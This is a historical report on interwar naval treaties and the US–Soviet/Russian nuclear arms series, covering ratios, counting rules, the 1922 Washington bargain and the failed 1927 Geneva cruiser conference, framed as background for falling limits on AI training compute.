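# Stepwise arms reductions between rival powers, from the Washington Naval Treaty to New START, and what they suggest for falling limits on AI training

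## The two series of treaties and the terms needed to follow them

Rival powers have twice tried to reduce their arms in steps through a series of treaties. From 1922 to 1936, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy negotiated limits on warships. From 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, did the same for long-range nuclear weapons. The last of their treaties expired in February 2026.

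Both series produced real limits. Under the Washington naval treaty, printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), the United States, the British Empire and Japan had to dispose of nearly every battleship and battlecruiser, built or under construction, that was not on an agreed list. The nuclear powers went from a ceiling of 6,000 warheads each in 1991 to one of 1,550 in 2010, and they recognised in the preamble to the *New START Treaty* that the cuts promised in 1991 had been made. Yet no numerical limit from either series is in force today. The question is why governments that had repeatedly accepted ceilings, and had destroyed weapons to meet them, stopped accepting them.

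A training ceiling would limit the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that a developer may use to train one AI model. Some supporters want the ceiling to fall over time because improved methods yield more capability from the same amount of computing each year, so a fixed ceiling would allow increasingly capable models.

### Freezing, capping and reducing

A freeze holds forces at their current levels. The clearest example comes from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). In the resulting *Interim Agreement* (1972), the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to start building fixed launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles after 1 July 1972, though they could finish those already under construction. The agreement gives no totals for these launchers, but the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* puts them at 1,054 American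 silos and 1,618 Soviet ones, which shows how a freeze preserves any existing inequality. A freeze on numbers also does not stop improvement, and both sides kept the right to modernise and replace their missiles.

A cap is an upper limit, which may be well above what anyone owns. The Washington Naval Treaty allowed the United States and Britain 135,000 tons of aircraft carriers each when no navy had that much, so both could build more.

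A reduction obliges the parties to give up weapons they already have, usually on a timetable. The US Department of State's *START Treaty* lists three deadlines for START I, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991. Each side had to cut its warheads to 9,150 within three years of the treaty taking effect, 7,950 within five and 6,000 within seven. The limit on missiles and bombers was 2,100 at the first deadline, 1,900 at the second and 1,600 at the third.

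One treaty can do all of this at once, as the Washington treaty did for capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). With a few exceptions, it barred the parties from beginning new capital ships until November 1931. It also capped total tonnage and required surplus ships to be scrapped. Even so, the American list of retained ships would rise from 500,650 tons to 525,850 once two new battleships replaced two old ones. The British list would fall from 580,450 tons to 558,950, still above the British ceiling of 525,000. That ceiling applied to replacement tonnage, so Britain would come under it only as new ships replaced old ones.

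Negotiators also had to settle how the parties' ceilings should compare. A ratio is an agreed proportion between ceilings. The Washington treaty allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships each and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3, and it set the same ratio for carriers. Parity means equal ceilings, even if the forces under them differ. SALT II, formally the *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), allowed each side a total of 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers and let it choose its own mix.

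A single treaty can set a ratio for one class of weapon and parity for another. The London treaty of 1930, the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, limited Japan to 105,500 tons of destroyers and the United States and Britain to 150,000 each, but allowed all three 52,700 tons of submarines. SALT I's ceilings on submarine launchers, 710 for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union, started from what each side had afloat or under construction. The agreement set neither parity nor a ratio.

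### The rounds

A round is one negotiation in a series, and the drafters of each round usually provided for the next. The Washington powers agreed to confer again about eight years after their treaty took effect, to consider technical and scientific developments. In London in 1930, they promised to meet in 1935 to draw up a replacement. The three governments that signed the *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* in 1936 planned consultations for late 1940 and a conference in 1941. SALT I lasted five years and committed the parties to keep negotiating. Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin, in their *Russia-United States Joint Statement on Parameters on Future Reduction in Nuclear Forces* (1997), agreed to open talks on a START III as soon as START II took effect.

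Most of these treaties had an expiry date, so a limit could lapse without anyone breaking it if no successor was in place by then. The Washington treaty was a little more durable, since it would have continued past 1936 unless one of the parties gave two years' notice.

The figures in the table come from the texts of the agreements, apart from the SALT I silo totals.

| Round | Main limit | Tighter than before? | Fate |
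|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, 1922 | Capital ships: 525,000 tons each for the US and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, 175,000 each for France and Italy | First of the naval series | In force from 1923; ended on 31 December 1936 after Japan gave notice |
| Geneva, 1927 | None; the aim was a limit on cruisers, destroyers and submarines | No | The US, Britain and Japan broke off without a treaty |
| London, 1930 | No new capital ships in 1931–36 for the US, Britain and Japan, and nine fewer old ones; cruisers at 323,500 tons (US), 339,000 (Britain) and 208,850 (Japan); submarines at 52,700 tons each | Yes | Numerical limits expired on 31 December 1936 |
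| London, 1935–36 | No totals; no capital ship above 35,000 tons or with guns above 14 inches (16 if another Washington power stayed out) | No on totals; yes on the size of some ships | The US, France and Britain signed; due to last until the end of 1942, but lapsed with the war in 1939 |
| SALT I, 1972 | No new land-based silos (1,054 US, 1,618 Soviet); at most 710 US and 950 Soviet submarine launchers | First of the nuclear series | Five-year term ended in October 1977; both sides went on observing it |
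| SALT II, 1979 | 2,400 launchers and heavy bombers each, falling to 2,250 from 1981 | Yes | Neither side ratified it |
| START I, 1991 | 1,600 deployed missiles and bombers each, with 6,000 warheads | Yes | In force from 1994; expired in December 2009 |
| START II, 1993 | 3,000–3,500 warheads each by 2003, none of them on land-based missiles of multiple-warhead types | Yes | Never took effect |
| START III framework, 1997 | 2,000–2,500 warheads each by the end of 2007 | Yes, as a plan | No treaty followed |
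| SORT, 2002 | 1,700–2,200 warheads each by the end of 2012 | Yes | In force from 2003; New START replaced it in 2011 |
| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 800 launchers and bombers in all | Yes | In force from 2011; expired in February 2026 |

Geneva, SALT II, START II and the START III framework left no treaty in force, but none of these failures ended its series. London followed Geneva, and START I followed SALT II. After START II and START III had both failed, Presidents Bush and Putin signed SORT, the *Treaty on Strategic Offensive Reductions* (2002), which set a lower limit than either. A failed round alone is therefore weak evidence that a series is over.

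An agreement could also influence forces without taking legal effect. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reports that Washington and Moscow both honoured the terms of SALT II until 1986, although neither had ratified it. The *START II Treaty* is a less encouraging example. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, delays in ratification forced the two governments to postpone its deadlines, the final one from the start of 2003 to the end of 2007. The treaty never took effect.

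START I is the best example of a timetable that the parties completed. They finished its cuts in 2001, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which was on schedule, seven years after the treaty took effect. SORT was in force from June 2003 until 5 February 2011, when New START superseded it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Arms Control*. New START had a ten-year term that could be extended by at most five years, so everyone knew from the start that it would end by February 2026.

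### What the treaties counted

Whether one round of negotiations tightened the limits set by an earlier one depends partly on the unit used to measure them. The naval negotiators counted tons. The nuclear negotiators first counted missile launchers and later warheads, and they changed how they counted warheads more than once.

The Washington Naval Treaty defined a capital ship as a warship, other than an aircraft carrier, that exceeded 10,000 tons or carried a gun of more than 8 inches in calibre. The largest on any of the treaty's lists was the British battlecruiser *Hood*, at 41,200 tons. A cruiser of exactly 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns fell outside the definition, and the treaty did not limit how many of those a navy could build. Cruisers, destroyers and submarines were classed as auxiliary vessels, and their total tonnage was unlimited until 1930.

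The treaty measured ships in tons of standard displacement, meaning the weight of a ship ready for sea, with its crew, guns, ammunition and stores aboard, but without fuel or reserve feed water (spare water for its boilers). For example, a new battleship that leaves port weighing 39,000 tons, including 4,000 tons of fuel and reserve feed water, has a standard displacement of 35,000 tons, the most the treaty allowed for one ship. Ships already complete in 1922 kept the ratings their own navies had given them, so their figures are not strictly comparable between countries.

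The US Department of State's *START Treaty Definitions Annex* defines a launcher as a device that holds a missile, prepares it for launch and launches it. An underground silo is a launcher, and so is each missile tube on a submarine. Launchers were a convenient unit to count because they are large and hard to hide, and SALT I relied on "national technical means", chiefly satellites, for verification. Under START I, a deployed silo counted as holding a missile even if its owner had removed the missile without replacing it.

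A count of launchers does not show how many warheads each missile carries. With MIRVs (multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles), one missile carries several warheads, each able to strike a different target. The American Minuteman III was in service with up to three, and the Soviet Union had tested its RS-20 with ten, but a silo for either counted as one launcher. SALT II therefore set a separate limit of 1,320 on the combined number of launchers for MIRV missiles and bombers equipped for long-range cruise missiles. Satellites cannot see how many warheads are under a nose cone, so the two sides counted launchers by type. Once either side had flight-tested a missile with two or more independently targetable warheads, every launcher of a type tested for that missile counted against the limit, whatever it actually held.

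A counting rule is a convention for turning equipment into a number that can be compared with a ceiling. Counting rules matter most for deployed warheads, which are those counted as mounted on missiles or assigned to bombers in service. START I attributed a number of warheads to each type of missile and used that number, rather than the actual load, in the total. *New START at a Glance*, from the Arms Control Association, explains that New START counts the warheads actually on each missile. A Minuteman III carrying a single warhead therefore counts as one, even though it has room for three.

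The counting rule for bombers, by contrast, became less accurate. An American bomber equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads under START I, for the first 150 such aircraft, and as one under New START. Fifty of them would go from 500 counted warheads to 50 with no weapons removed. Some of the fall in the warhead limit from 6,000 to 1,550 therefore reflects the change in counting rules, though the limit on deployed missiles and bombers also fell, from 1,600 to 700, and the rules for counting those changed much less. SORT's limit is even harder to compare because the treaty contains no counting rule, although the Congressional Research Service records that Russia had wanted one. Under New START, a warhead that either side removes from a missile and stores no longer counts towards the total, although it still exists.

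## How the naval ratio was set in 1922 and why Japan accepted less

Counting rules mattered at Washington too. The American case for the 5:5:3 ratio depended on how much an unfinished battleship should count toward a navy's strength, and in 1921 the United States had more unfinished battleships than any other country.

### The building race and the American offer

The American programme of 1916 called for ten battleships and six battlecruisers. By November 1921 one of the sixteen was complete, and the government had spent more than $330 million on the rest. Japan was pursuing an "eight-eight fleet" of eight battleships and eight battlecruisers. Britain, with a weakened economy and labour unrest, had four more ships of the *Hood* type under way to try to keep its position, as Erik Goldstein explains in his chapter of Goldstein and Maurer's *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (1994).

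Charles Evans Hughes, the American Secretary of State, presided over the conference. He believed that governments could end naval competition but could not regulate it, because every building programme gave a rival grounds for another. He could also learn from the Hague peace conferences of 1899 and 1907, which had taken up arms limitation but produced only resolutions in favour of further study. So on 12 November 1921, at an opening session that most people expected to be a formality, Hughes presented a plan that listed individual ships by name. Two days later the US Senate ordered the speech and the plan printed as *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*.

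| | New ships to give up | Old ships to scrap | Total tonnage | Capital ships left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 15 (618,000 tons) | 15 (227,740 tons) | 845,740 | 18 |
| Britain | 4 (172,000 tons) | 19 (411,375 tons) | 583,375 | 22 |
| Japan | 7 (289,100 tons) | 10 (159,828 tons) | 448,928 | 10 |

The Associated Press, in *Hughes Thrills Arms Delegates* (1921), put the total at 66 ships and 1,878,043 tons. The rows above add up to the same tonnage but 70 ships, so the count of 66 evidently leaves out the four British ships of the *Hood* type, while the tonnage includes them. Japan was also to drop eight more ships that existed only as plans.

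Hughes proposed that nobody should build capital ships for ten years and that no later ship should exceed 35,000 tons. The Spectator (1921) reported that once replacement began, the American and British fleets could rise to 500,000 tons each and the Japanese fleet to 300,000. The treaty set the ceilings at 525,000 and 315,000 tons, though some later accounts give the round numbers from the proposal instead. Hughes also wanted the same ratio for cruisers and destroyers (450,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 270,000 for Japan) and for submarines (90,000 each and 54,000 for Japan), but the treaty did not limit the total tonnage of any of these ships. He postponed the question of French and Italian shares until the three largest navies had settled their own.

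### Existing strength, counted two ways

Hughes proposed dividing the tonnage according to each navy's existing strength. He defended the choice in a telegram to Tokyo, which appears in American diplomatic papers as *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*. He wrote that if governments argued from their needs, they would return to competitive building. He denied having picked a ratio for Japan. His experts had added up the capital ships afloat and the finished portion of those under construction, so a half-built ship counted for half its tonnage. By that count, Japan had closer to 5 tons than 6 for every 10 American tons, and he said he had rounded up to 6 to be generous.

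A rough calculation supports him. If the United States had completed its fifteen new ships and kept the eighteen the treaty listed, it would have had about 1,119,000 tons. Japan's retained and unfinished ships would have totaled about 557,000 tons, almost exactly half as much.

The Japanese delegation counted only finished ships, which gave a ratio of 147:100:70.5 for Britain, the United States and Japan, according to 1914-1918-online's *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (2021). Naval officers from the three countries compared calculations and found no important disagreement about the figures. The State Department's *Memorandum by the Secretary of State of a Conversation with Ambassador Jusserand* (1921) records Hughes telling the French ambassador that the dispute was over whether to count ships under construction. Hughes thought these ships were plainly part of American strength.

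Both positions were defensible. An unfinished battleship cannot fight, but the United States was being asked to give up ships that would soon have been at sea. A ratio based on existing strength therefore depended on which ships were counted, and Hughes's method favoured whichever power had the most under construction when the talks opened. On the Japanese count, Britain had more reason to complain than Japan, because it was giving up a lead of nearly half for equality. Britain accepted because the alternative was a race that would have left the Royal Navy in third place, according to 1914-1918-online.

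### Where the 70 per cent came from

Japan's demand for 70 per cent of American naval strength long predated the conference. Sadao Asada, in his chapter of Goldstein and Maurer, traces it to the naval doctrine behind the Imperial National Defence Policy of 1907. Japanese planners assumed that a fleet crossing an ocean to attack would need at least a 50 per cent advantage over the defender. An American fleet of 10 would have a 43 per cent advantage over a Japanese fleet of 7, which is too little, but a 67 per cent advantage over a fleet of 6, which is more than enough.

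On this premise, Japan needed at least two thirds of American strength, the ratio at which the American fleet would be 50 per cent stronger. A compromise at 65 per cent would not have met this requirement, because it would still have left the Americans 54 per cent stronger. The difference between 60 and 70 per cent was small in tonnage. Under the final American ceiling, 70 per cent would have given Japan 367,500 tons instead of 315,000, a difference of 52,500 tons, or one and a half battleships of the largest size the treaty allowed.

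Those 52,500 tons look more important under a standard model of gunnery battles, in which every ship can fire at any enemy ship. A larger fleet has more guns and also spreads the enemy's fire over more targets, so its fighting power grows with the square of the number of ships. Ten ships have a fighting power of 100, compared with 49 for seven ships and 36 for six. If the American fleet lost three of its ten ships on the way across the Pacific, a 70 per cent fleet would meet it as an equal. A 60 per cent fleet would still be weaker, at 36 to 49, and in a fight to the finish it would lose with three or four American ships still afloat.

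The squares help to show what was at stake, but Japan based its figure on the simpler 50 per cent premise. American officers also used a simple rule, which Zimm describes in *American Calculations of Battleline Strength, 1941-2*. They assumed that a fleet lost a tenth of its effectiveness for every 1,000 nautical miles it operated from its main base, because of fouled hulls, missed maintenance, poor morale and attacks on the way. In the western Pacific, the American fleet would lose 30 per cent, so a 10:7 advantage would shrink to 7:7, and 10:6 to 7:6.

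The result depends on what the lost 30 per cent consists of. If three American ships in ten are missing, the square law gives both fleets a strength of 49. If all ten arrive but shoot 30 per cent less well, it gives the Americans 70 against Japan's 49, which is still a large lead. Equality at 70 per cent is therefore a product of rough planning rules, but the two navies' rules agreed closely and each government's admirals took them seriously. Even at 7:6, the Americans had little reason for confidence. Zimm reports that their war games of a direct advance to the Philippines generally showed a risk of disaster.

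Vice-Admiral Kato Kanji, the chief naval expert in the Japanese delegation, argued that planners who start from the same premises will reach the same conclusion, and that this was why the United States insisted on 60 per cent and Japan on 70. A fleet just strong enough to make Japan safe was also just strong enough to keep the Americans from reaching the Philippines, so no ratio could satisfy both navies unless the rest of the strategic situation changed.

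### Bases in exchange for battleships

The powers resolved the dispute by bargaining over bases as well as ships. Kato Tomosaburo, Japan's navy minister and chief delegate, thought that American bases in Guam and the Philippines mattered more than a few points of ratio. On 1 December he suggested to Arthur Balfour, the head of the British delegation, that the powers stop fortifying the Pacific, and he put the idea to Hughes the next day. Pell's *Memorandum of Conversation* records extracts from the minutes, which an American official read aloud at a State Department meeting in 1936.

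Kato told Hughes and Balfour that he still believed Japan was entitled to 70 per cent, but he did not want to argue the technical case. His difficulty was justifying 60 per cent at home. He said that news of American fortifications in the Pacific always caused alarm in Japan, so it would help him if the United States agreed to add nothing to its bases and defences in Guam, the Philippines and Hawaii. Japan would then leave Formosa (now Taiwan), the Pescadores and Oshima unfortified.

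The day before, Hughes had offered to let either country fortify after giving notice, and the other could then withdraw from the naval agreement. He now said he might consider a mutual freeze, but only if Japan accepted both the American naval plan and the Four-Power Treaty, in which the United States, Britain, France and Japan promised to respect one another's Pacific islands.

The resulting Article XIX barred the three powers from building new fortifications or naval bases, enlarging repair facilities or strengthening coastal defences in the territories it covered. The American territories included Guam, the Philippines and the Aleutians, but not Hawaii. Britain accepted the freeze for Hong Kong and its island possessions east of 110 degrees longitude, except those near Canada and those of Australia and New Zealand. Japan accepted it for Formosa, the Pescadores, the Kuriles, the Bonins,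 Amami-Oshima and the Loochoo (Ryukyu) islands.

By the American rule of thumb, this was worth more to Japan than the missing ten points. With a full naval base in the Philippines, the American fleet could have fought at near its full strength, and its advantage over a 70 per cent Japanese fleet would have been 10:7, or 43 per cent. Without the base, its advantage over a 60 per cent fleet was 7:6, or 17 per cent.

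That comparison assumes the United States would otherwise have built the base, which is doubtful. At the 1936 meeting, Admiral Standley said the United States had held the Philippines for 38 years without fortifying them, and General Embick said the army considered them indefensible. Norman Davis, the diplomat who led the discussion, valued the concession more highly. He thought the United States had given up superiority in the Pacific in return for a pledge of political stability, and that instability had followed.

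Kato also objected to scrapping the *Mutsu*, which Hughes had listed among Japan's unfinished ships. Kato replied that it had already steamed 500 miles under its own power and was now in commission, which made it hard to exclude under any definition of existing strength. Hughes let Japan keep it in place of an older battleship, the *Settsu*. To restore the balance, the United States could finish two more ships and Britain could build two new ones. According to the naval history site Navy General Board, the dispute left the treaty with five more battleships than Hughes had first proposed. The ceilings on replacement tonnage also rose by 5%, from 500,000 to 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and from 300,000 to 315,000 for Japan, which kept the ratio intact.

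### The two Katos

Kato Tomosaburo had designed the eight-eight fleet, and by Asada's account he was the first to recognise that Japan would never complete it. In February 1919 he told a budget subcommittee of the Japanese parliament that Japan could not compete with the United States. A recession followed the war. Kato had concluded from the fighting in Europe that armaments were only as good as the industry behind them, and he thought the essence of national defence was avoiding war with America through diplomacy. Hughes's speech astonished him, but he decided at once that Japan had to accept the proposal.

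Kato Kanji drew the opposite conclusion from the same American industrial capacity. The United States could build warships quickly once a war began, so it could manage with a modest fleet in peacetime. Japan could not, because it would need to win a decisive battle early with the ships it already had. He also argued from national honour that Japan, as a sovereign state, was entitled to equality and that 70 per cent was already a concession.

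Kato Kanji's strategic argument was strong. A limit on ships doesn't limit shipyards, so the country that can build fastest keeps its advantage for when the limit ends. But without a limit, that country would have gained its advantage sooner. Even if both sides only finished what they had started, Japan would have had about half the American tonnage, so it had more to gain from a limit than he acknowledged.

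Kato Tomosaburo won because of his authority. Prime Minister Hara Kei had sent him to Washington because he believed nobody else could restrain the navy. In July 1921 a naval committee had told Kato Tomosaburo that Japan absolutely required 70 per cent, and he ignored it. During the conference Kato Kanji went behind his chief's back and ordered the telegraph officer to send his objections to the Naval General Staff. But Kato Tomosaburo had already used a private channel to his vice-minister to obtain the approval of the government and of Fleet Admiral Togo, the navy's most revered figure.

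Civilian leaders in Tokyo helped Japan accept a lower ratio by treating it as a diplomatic matter. In *The Ambassador in Japan (Warren) to the Secretary of State*, the American ambassador reported in December how the foreign minister, Uchida, had explained the negotiations to the Privy Council, the emperor's advisory body. Uchida said the government had taken the question away from the naval experts and given it to the delegation to settle as part of a wider Pacific agreement. He argued that the Western powers would stand together and that Japan must not be isolated. The councillors understood that the delegation would not insist on 70 per cent and did not discuss the point.

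The Press Association's *The Naval Ratio* gave newspapers a simpler account, calling Japan's acceptance unconditional, though coupled with a plea for the *Mutsu*. The minutes and Warren's telegram show that Japan accepted partly in return for the fortification freeze and the Four-Power Treaty.

The agreement was vulnerable because it depended so heavily on Kato Tomosaburo's standing. He was already ill with cancer and died in August 1923. On the day Japan accepted 60 per cent, Kato Kanji had shouted in tears that for him the war with America started that day, and his followers later led the revolt against the ratio.

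### What the codebreakers knew

The American negotiators could read some of Tokyo's instructions to its delegates. Herbert Yardley ran a codebreaking office, the "Black Chamber", for the State Department and the army. The U.S. Army credits his staff with deciphering or translating nearly 5,000 messages over a few months. The most valuable telegrams disclosed the lowest ratio Japan's government would accept.

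Official historians disagree about how much the decrypts mattered. The NSA's *Yardley and Yap* credits Yardley's bureau with the American success in out-negotiating Japan. A longer official study, the U.S. Department of Defense's *United States Cryptologic History*, accepts that the decrypts helped Hughes hold out for 60 percent, but suggests that he might have got it anyway. Britain and the United States both wanted 5:5:3 and had strong bargaining positions, and the *New York Times* had guessed Japan's limit without access to the telegrams.

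The diplomatic record supports the more cautious view. In mid-November the press was already quoting Kato Tomosaburo as wanting only slightly more than 60 per cent in general tonnage, though he hoped for near equality in defensive vessels. By early December Warren had learned from contacts in Tokyo that the government would give way. British codebreakers missed the key instructions because Tokyo sent them straight to Washington over cables that Britain could not tap, but this did Britain no visible harm. The decrypts Hughes saw probably gave him confidence that he could refuse a compromise without wrecking the conference. They do not explain why Tokyo could tolerate 60 per cent, which had more to do with money, bases and Kato himself.

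### The ceilings and the ships

The treaty's ceilings differed from the fleets the powers had when they left Washington. The treaty lists French and Italian ships in metric tons, which this report converts to the long tons the treaty uses elsewhere.

| Power | Ceiling (tons) | Ceiling, US = 100 | Kept at first (tons) | Kept, US = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 100 | 500,650 | 100 |
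| Britain | 525,000 | 100 | 580,450 | 116 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 60 | 301,320 | 60 |
| France | 175,000 | 33 | 217,700 | 43 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 33 | 179,900 | 36 |

Japan's retained tonnage matched its ratio almost exactly at first, but it would fall to 57 per cent of the American total once the United States finished its two extra ships and scrapped the two old ones they replaced. Britain began 16 per cent ahead of the United States and would still be 6 per cent ahead after the planned replacement of old ships with new ones.

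France and Italy received equal ceilings even though France kept about a fifth more tonnage, so existing strength did not determine their shares. During the ten-year pause in building, the balance depended on the treaty's lists of the ships each country could keep. The ceilings were agreed limits on the fleets that would follow.

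## Cruisers, the failed Geneva conference and the search for a common measure

The Washington treaty limited the size and guns of each cruiser but not the number of cruisers. Article XI, reproduced by the National Library of New Zealand, capped warships other than capital ships and aircraft carriers at 10,000 tons, and Article XII barred new ones from carrying guns above 8 inches. Fifty years later, SALT I similarly limited launchers but left room to add warheads.

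### The treaty cruiser

In early 1927 the average British cruiser in service displaced about 5,000 tons, half the treaty's maximum, but the maximum soon became the normal size for new cruisers. *Peace and Disarmament* (Fanning, 1994) quotes a memorandum to a congressional committee in which Rear Admiral Andrew Long explained why. Long sat on the General Board, a panel of senior officers that advised the US Navy on ship design. He wrote that a 10,000-ton cruiser with 6-inch guns would have no chance of victory if it met one of the same size with 8-inch guns. A navy that built below the limit therefore risked defeat unless its rivals did the same.

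The Admiralty, which ran the Royal Navy, thought the Washington conference had forced this type of cruiser on Britain. An American naval constructor, Captain Van Keuren, later called it "an artificial type", because designers had given up armour to get the speed and the heavier guns. *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones* (Braisted, 1991) describes Van Keuren's criticism and counts the 8-inch ships each power had under way in 1927. The other figures below come from an official British return for 1 February 1927, which appears in *The British Government and the Naval Disarmament Conference in Geneva (1927)* (Szudarek, 2014).

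| | Cruisers built | Building or funded | Projected | 8-inch treaty cruisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British Empire | 48 | 14 | 9 | 13 building |
| United States | 32 | 5 | 13 | 2 laid down, of 8 authorised |
| Japan | 33 | 6 | 4 | 8 building or projected |

Tonnage was a poor guide to which navy was stronger. The United States had 269,425 tons of completed cruisers to Britain's 238,400, but some of the American ships were 34 years old, while the oldest British one was 16.

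### Three powers at Geneva

In February 1927 President Coolidge invited the other four Washington powers to a conference on cruisers, destroyers and submarines. France refused. It held that navies could not be limited separately from armies and air forces, and it wanted each navy to have a single total tonnage to divide among ship types as it liked. It also feared having to accept parity with Italy again, this time in smaller ships. Italy declined too, and both countries sent only observers. Their absence made the cruiser question harder, because France's submarines had led Britain to refuse cruiser limits in 1921, and France now had more submarines. The British delegates wanted any treaty to include a right to revise it if France and Italy built up their fleets.

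The other three delegations arrived without having compared plans. The Admiralty hoped to surprise the conference as Hughes had done in 1921. Rear Admiral Hilary Jones, the American navy's specialist on arms limitation, had visited London twice and believed that the British accepted the 5:5:3 ratio for every class of ship. The British had told him they were willing to discuss it, but had left open how many cruisers they would need.

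On 20 June Hugh Gibson, the American ambassador in Brussels, proposed extending the 5:5:3 ratio to cruisers, destroyers and submarines, measured by total tonnage. The United States and Britain would each have 250,000 to 300,000 tons of cruisers, and Japan 150,000 to 180,000. He proposed similar ranges for destroyers and submarines. William Bridgeman, the minister in charge of the Royal Navy, accepted the ratio only for the 10,000-ton cruisers. He wanted to limit smaller ones to 7,500 tons and 6-inch guns, with no ratio for their numbers. He did not say how many cruisers Britain wanted until the Americans pressed him eight days later, when he gave a figure of 70, totalling about 600,000 tons, twice the top of the American range.

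The Admiralty's figure of 70 was made up of 25 cruisers for the battle fleet, at five for every three of its 15 battleships, and 45 to protect trade. Admiral Jellicoe, who represented New Zealand, told the conference that 12 of those 45 would be refitting or refuelling at any time, leaving 33 to cover 80,000 miles of sea routes, or roughly one ship for every 2,500 miles. He also admitted that no fleet could keep every raider away from the trade routes. Fanning points out that this undercut his case, since it implied that no number of cruisers would be enough.

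By the same method, the Admiralty thought the United States needed 47 cruisers and Japan 21. Japan already had 33, and its government had come to Geneva to escape the 60 per cent ratio it had accepted in 1922. Its delegates, led by Admiral Saito Makoto, proposed that no country build beyond its existing ships and approved programmes. This would have kept Japan ahead of the United States in modern cruisers without mentioning a ratio. The delegates disliked the word so much that when a Japanese admiral used it in a private meeting, a colleague joked about a five-franc fine for every use. The navy wanted 70 per cent, as it had in 1921.

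### From 400,000 tons to adjournment

On 5 July the Americans raised their cruiser ceiling to 400,000 tons, but claimed the right to twenty-five 10,000-ton ships within it. If Britain matched those, it would have 150,000 tons left, enough for twenty 7,500-ton cruisers, making 45 cruisers in all. Bridgeman complained that Britain could not have both equal fighting power and enough ships.

The British and Japanese delegates then tried to settle between themselves, after Gibson said publicly that he felt sure he could join any agreement they reached. Their plan of 17 July gave Britain and the United States 500,000 tons each of cruisers and destroyers combined, and Japan 325,000 tons, or 65 per cent of that. It allowed Britain and the United States 12 heavy cruisers each, and Japan 8. Other new cruisers could not exceed 6,000 tons or carry guns above 6 inches.

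Neither Washington nor London liked the proposal. The American delegates objected to the higher Japanese ratio and to a clause that let each navy keep extra old ships, since Britain's and Japan's old ships were newer than America's. But they objected most to limiting most cruisers to 6-inch guns. The United States had few overseas bases, so it wanted large ships with a long range. Britain also had dozens of merchant ships that could mount 6-inch guns in wartime, which would give it a reserve fleet not counted under any treaty. The British replied that 8-inch guns on every cruiser would make their smaller ships obsolete and force them to build fewer, larger and more expensive ones.

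The Cabinet called its delegates home. They had already told the Americans that Britain did not dispute their right to parity, but several ministers, most forcefully Winston Churchill, refused to put parity in small cruisers into a treaty. They argued that equal numbers would leave Britain weaker, because British cruisers had to spread out along the empire's sea routes while American ones could gather wherever they chose. On 26 July the Cabinet voted on what to do if the Americans would not give way on gun size. Ten ministers wanted to insist on the 6-inch limit until 1936. Six, including both delegates, would have accepted 8-inch guns in a shorter agreement lasting until 1931.

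Gibson had no authority to sign a treaty with the 6-inch limit. On 2 August the Japanese suggested a pause until 1931, during which Britain and Japan would build only what they had already approved and the United States would not build past Britain. The Americans would consider this only if Britain kept its cruisers within 400,000 tons, and Britain refused. The conference adjourned on 4 August, and Lord Cecil, Bridgeman's fellow delegate, resigned from the government in protest at its policy.

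The Spectator (1927) blamed the Americans for insisting on total tonnage and ignoring Britain's need for small patrol ships. That is only partly fair, because the Americans had raised their ceiling by a third. Szudarek traces the dispute to the law of the sea in wartime. Britain wanted cruisers to stop neutral ships from trading with its enemies, while the United States wanted cruisers to protect its neutral trade from such a blockade. He sees almost no basis for a deal. Fanning puts more weight on the political leaders, who had overruled their admirals in 1921 but deferred to them in 1927. Later events support Fanning's view, because new leaders settled most of the cruiser dispute within about two years without resolving the blockade question.

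### Why equal cuts were unequal

Simple arithmetic explains the core of the quarrel. If every country's limit *L* is cut to the same fraction *k* of its present level, the ratios between the limits do not change. But a country that believes it needs at least *N* will agree only if *kL* is at least *N*, so *k* must be at least *N/L*. The country with the highest *N/L* therefore determines how deep the cut can go.

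Since the Americans insisted on parity, Britain's claim of 600,000 tons can serve as the starting limit *L* for both navies. The General Board was content with 300,000 tons, so the United States could accept any *k* down to one half. Britain said it needed all 600,000, so its lowest acceptable *k* was 1, and no cut was possible.

| Equal ceiling (tons) | *k* | What Britain could build | Short of 70 by |
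|---|---|---|---|
| 600,000 | 1 | 70 cruisers | 0 |
| 400,000 | 0.67 | 47 (12 of 10,000 tons, 35 of 8,000) | 23 |
| 300,000 | 0.50 | 30 of 10,000 tons | 40 |

The number of ships also depended on their size. With cruisers of 6,000 tons instead of 8,000, the 400,000-ton ceiling would have allowed Britain 58 ships instead of 47. The British therefore cared about the size of other countries' cruisers as well as their number, because if rivals built large ones, Britain would feel obliged to do the same and would get fewer ships from its tonnage.

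Part of Britain's requirement for 70 cruisers would have shrunk if all the powers had cut their fleets. The 25 fleet cruisers depended on the number of battleships, so halving the battle fleets would have halved that figure. The other 45 were based on the length of the sea routes, which would have stayed the same. If the powers had halved both their battleships and their cruisers, Britain would have had 35 cruisers but needed 57 or 58 by the Admiralty's own rule.

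The Admiralty thought Britain needed 70 cruisers and the United States 47, so unequal ceilings could have met both needs as it saw them. But the Americans insisted on parity, so the common ceiling had to be high enough for the country that wanted more, and the other country could then build up to it. Leopold Amery, a British minister, noted in his diary that a conference called to cut naval spending was turning into one for increasing navies. He wanted to accept parity anyway and hope that the Americans would not build.

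The Admiralty called its trade-protection needs "absolute and not relative", but Admiral Beatty, the head of the Royal Navy, told ministers that the total of 70 cruisers rested on the estimated strength of the other powers. The Cabinet also heard that if the United States built 70 cruisers, Japan would ask for 50, roughly 70 per cent of the American total, and the Admiralty would then need more than 70. On that reasoning no ceiling could have lasted, because each country's minimum rose with the others' permitted maximum.

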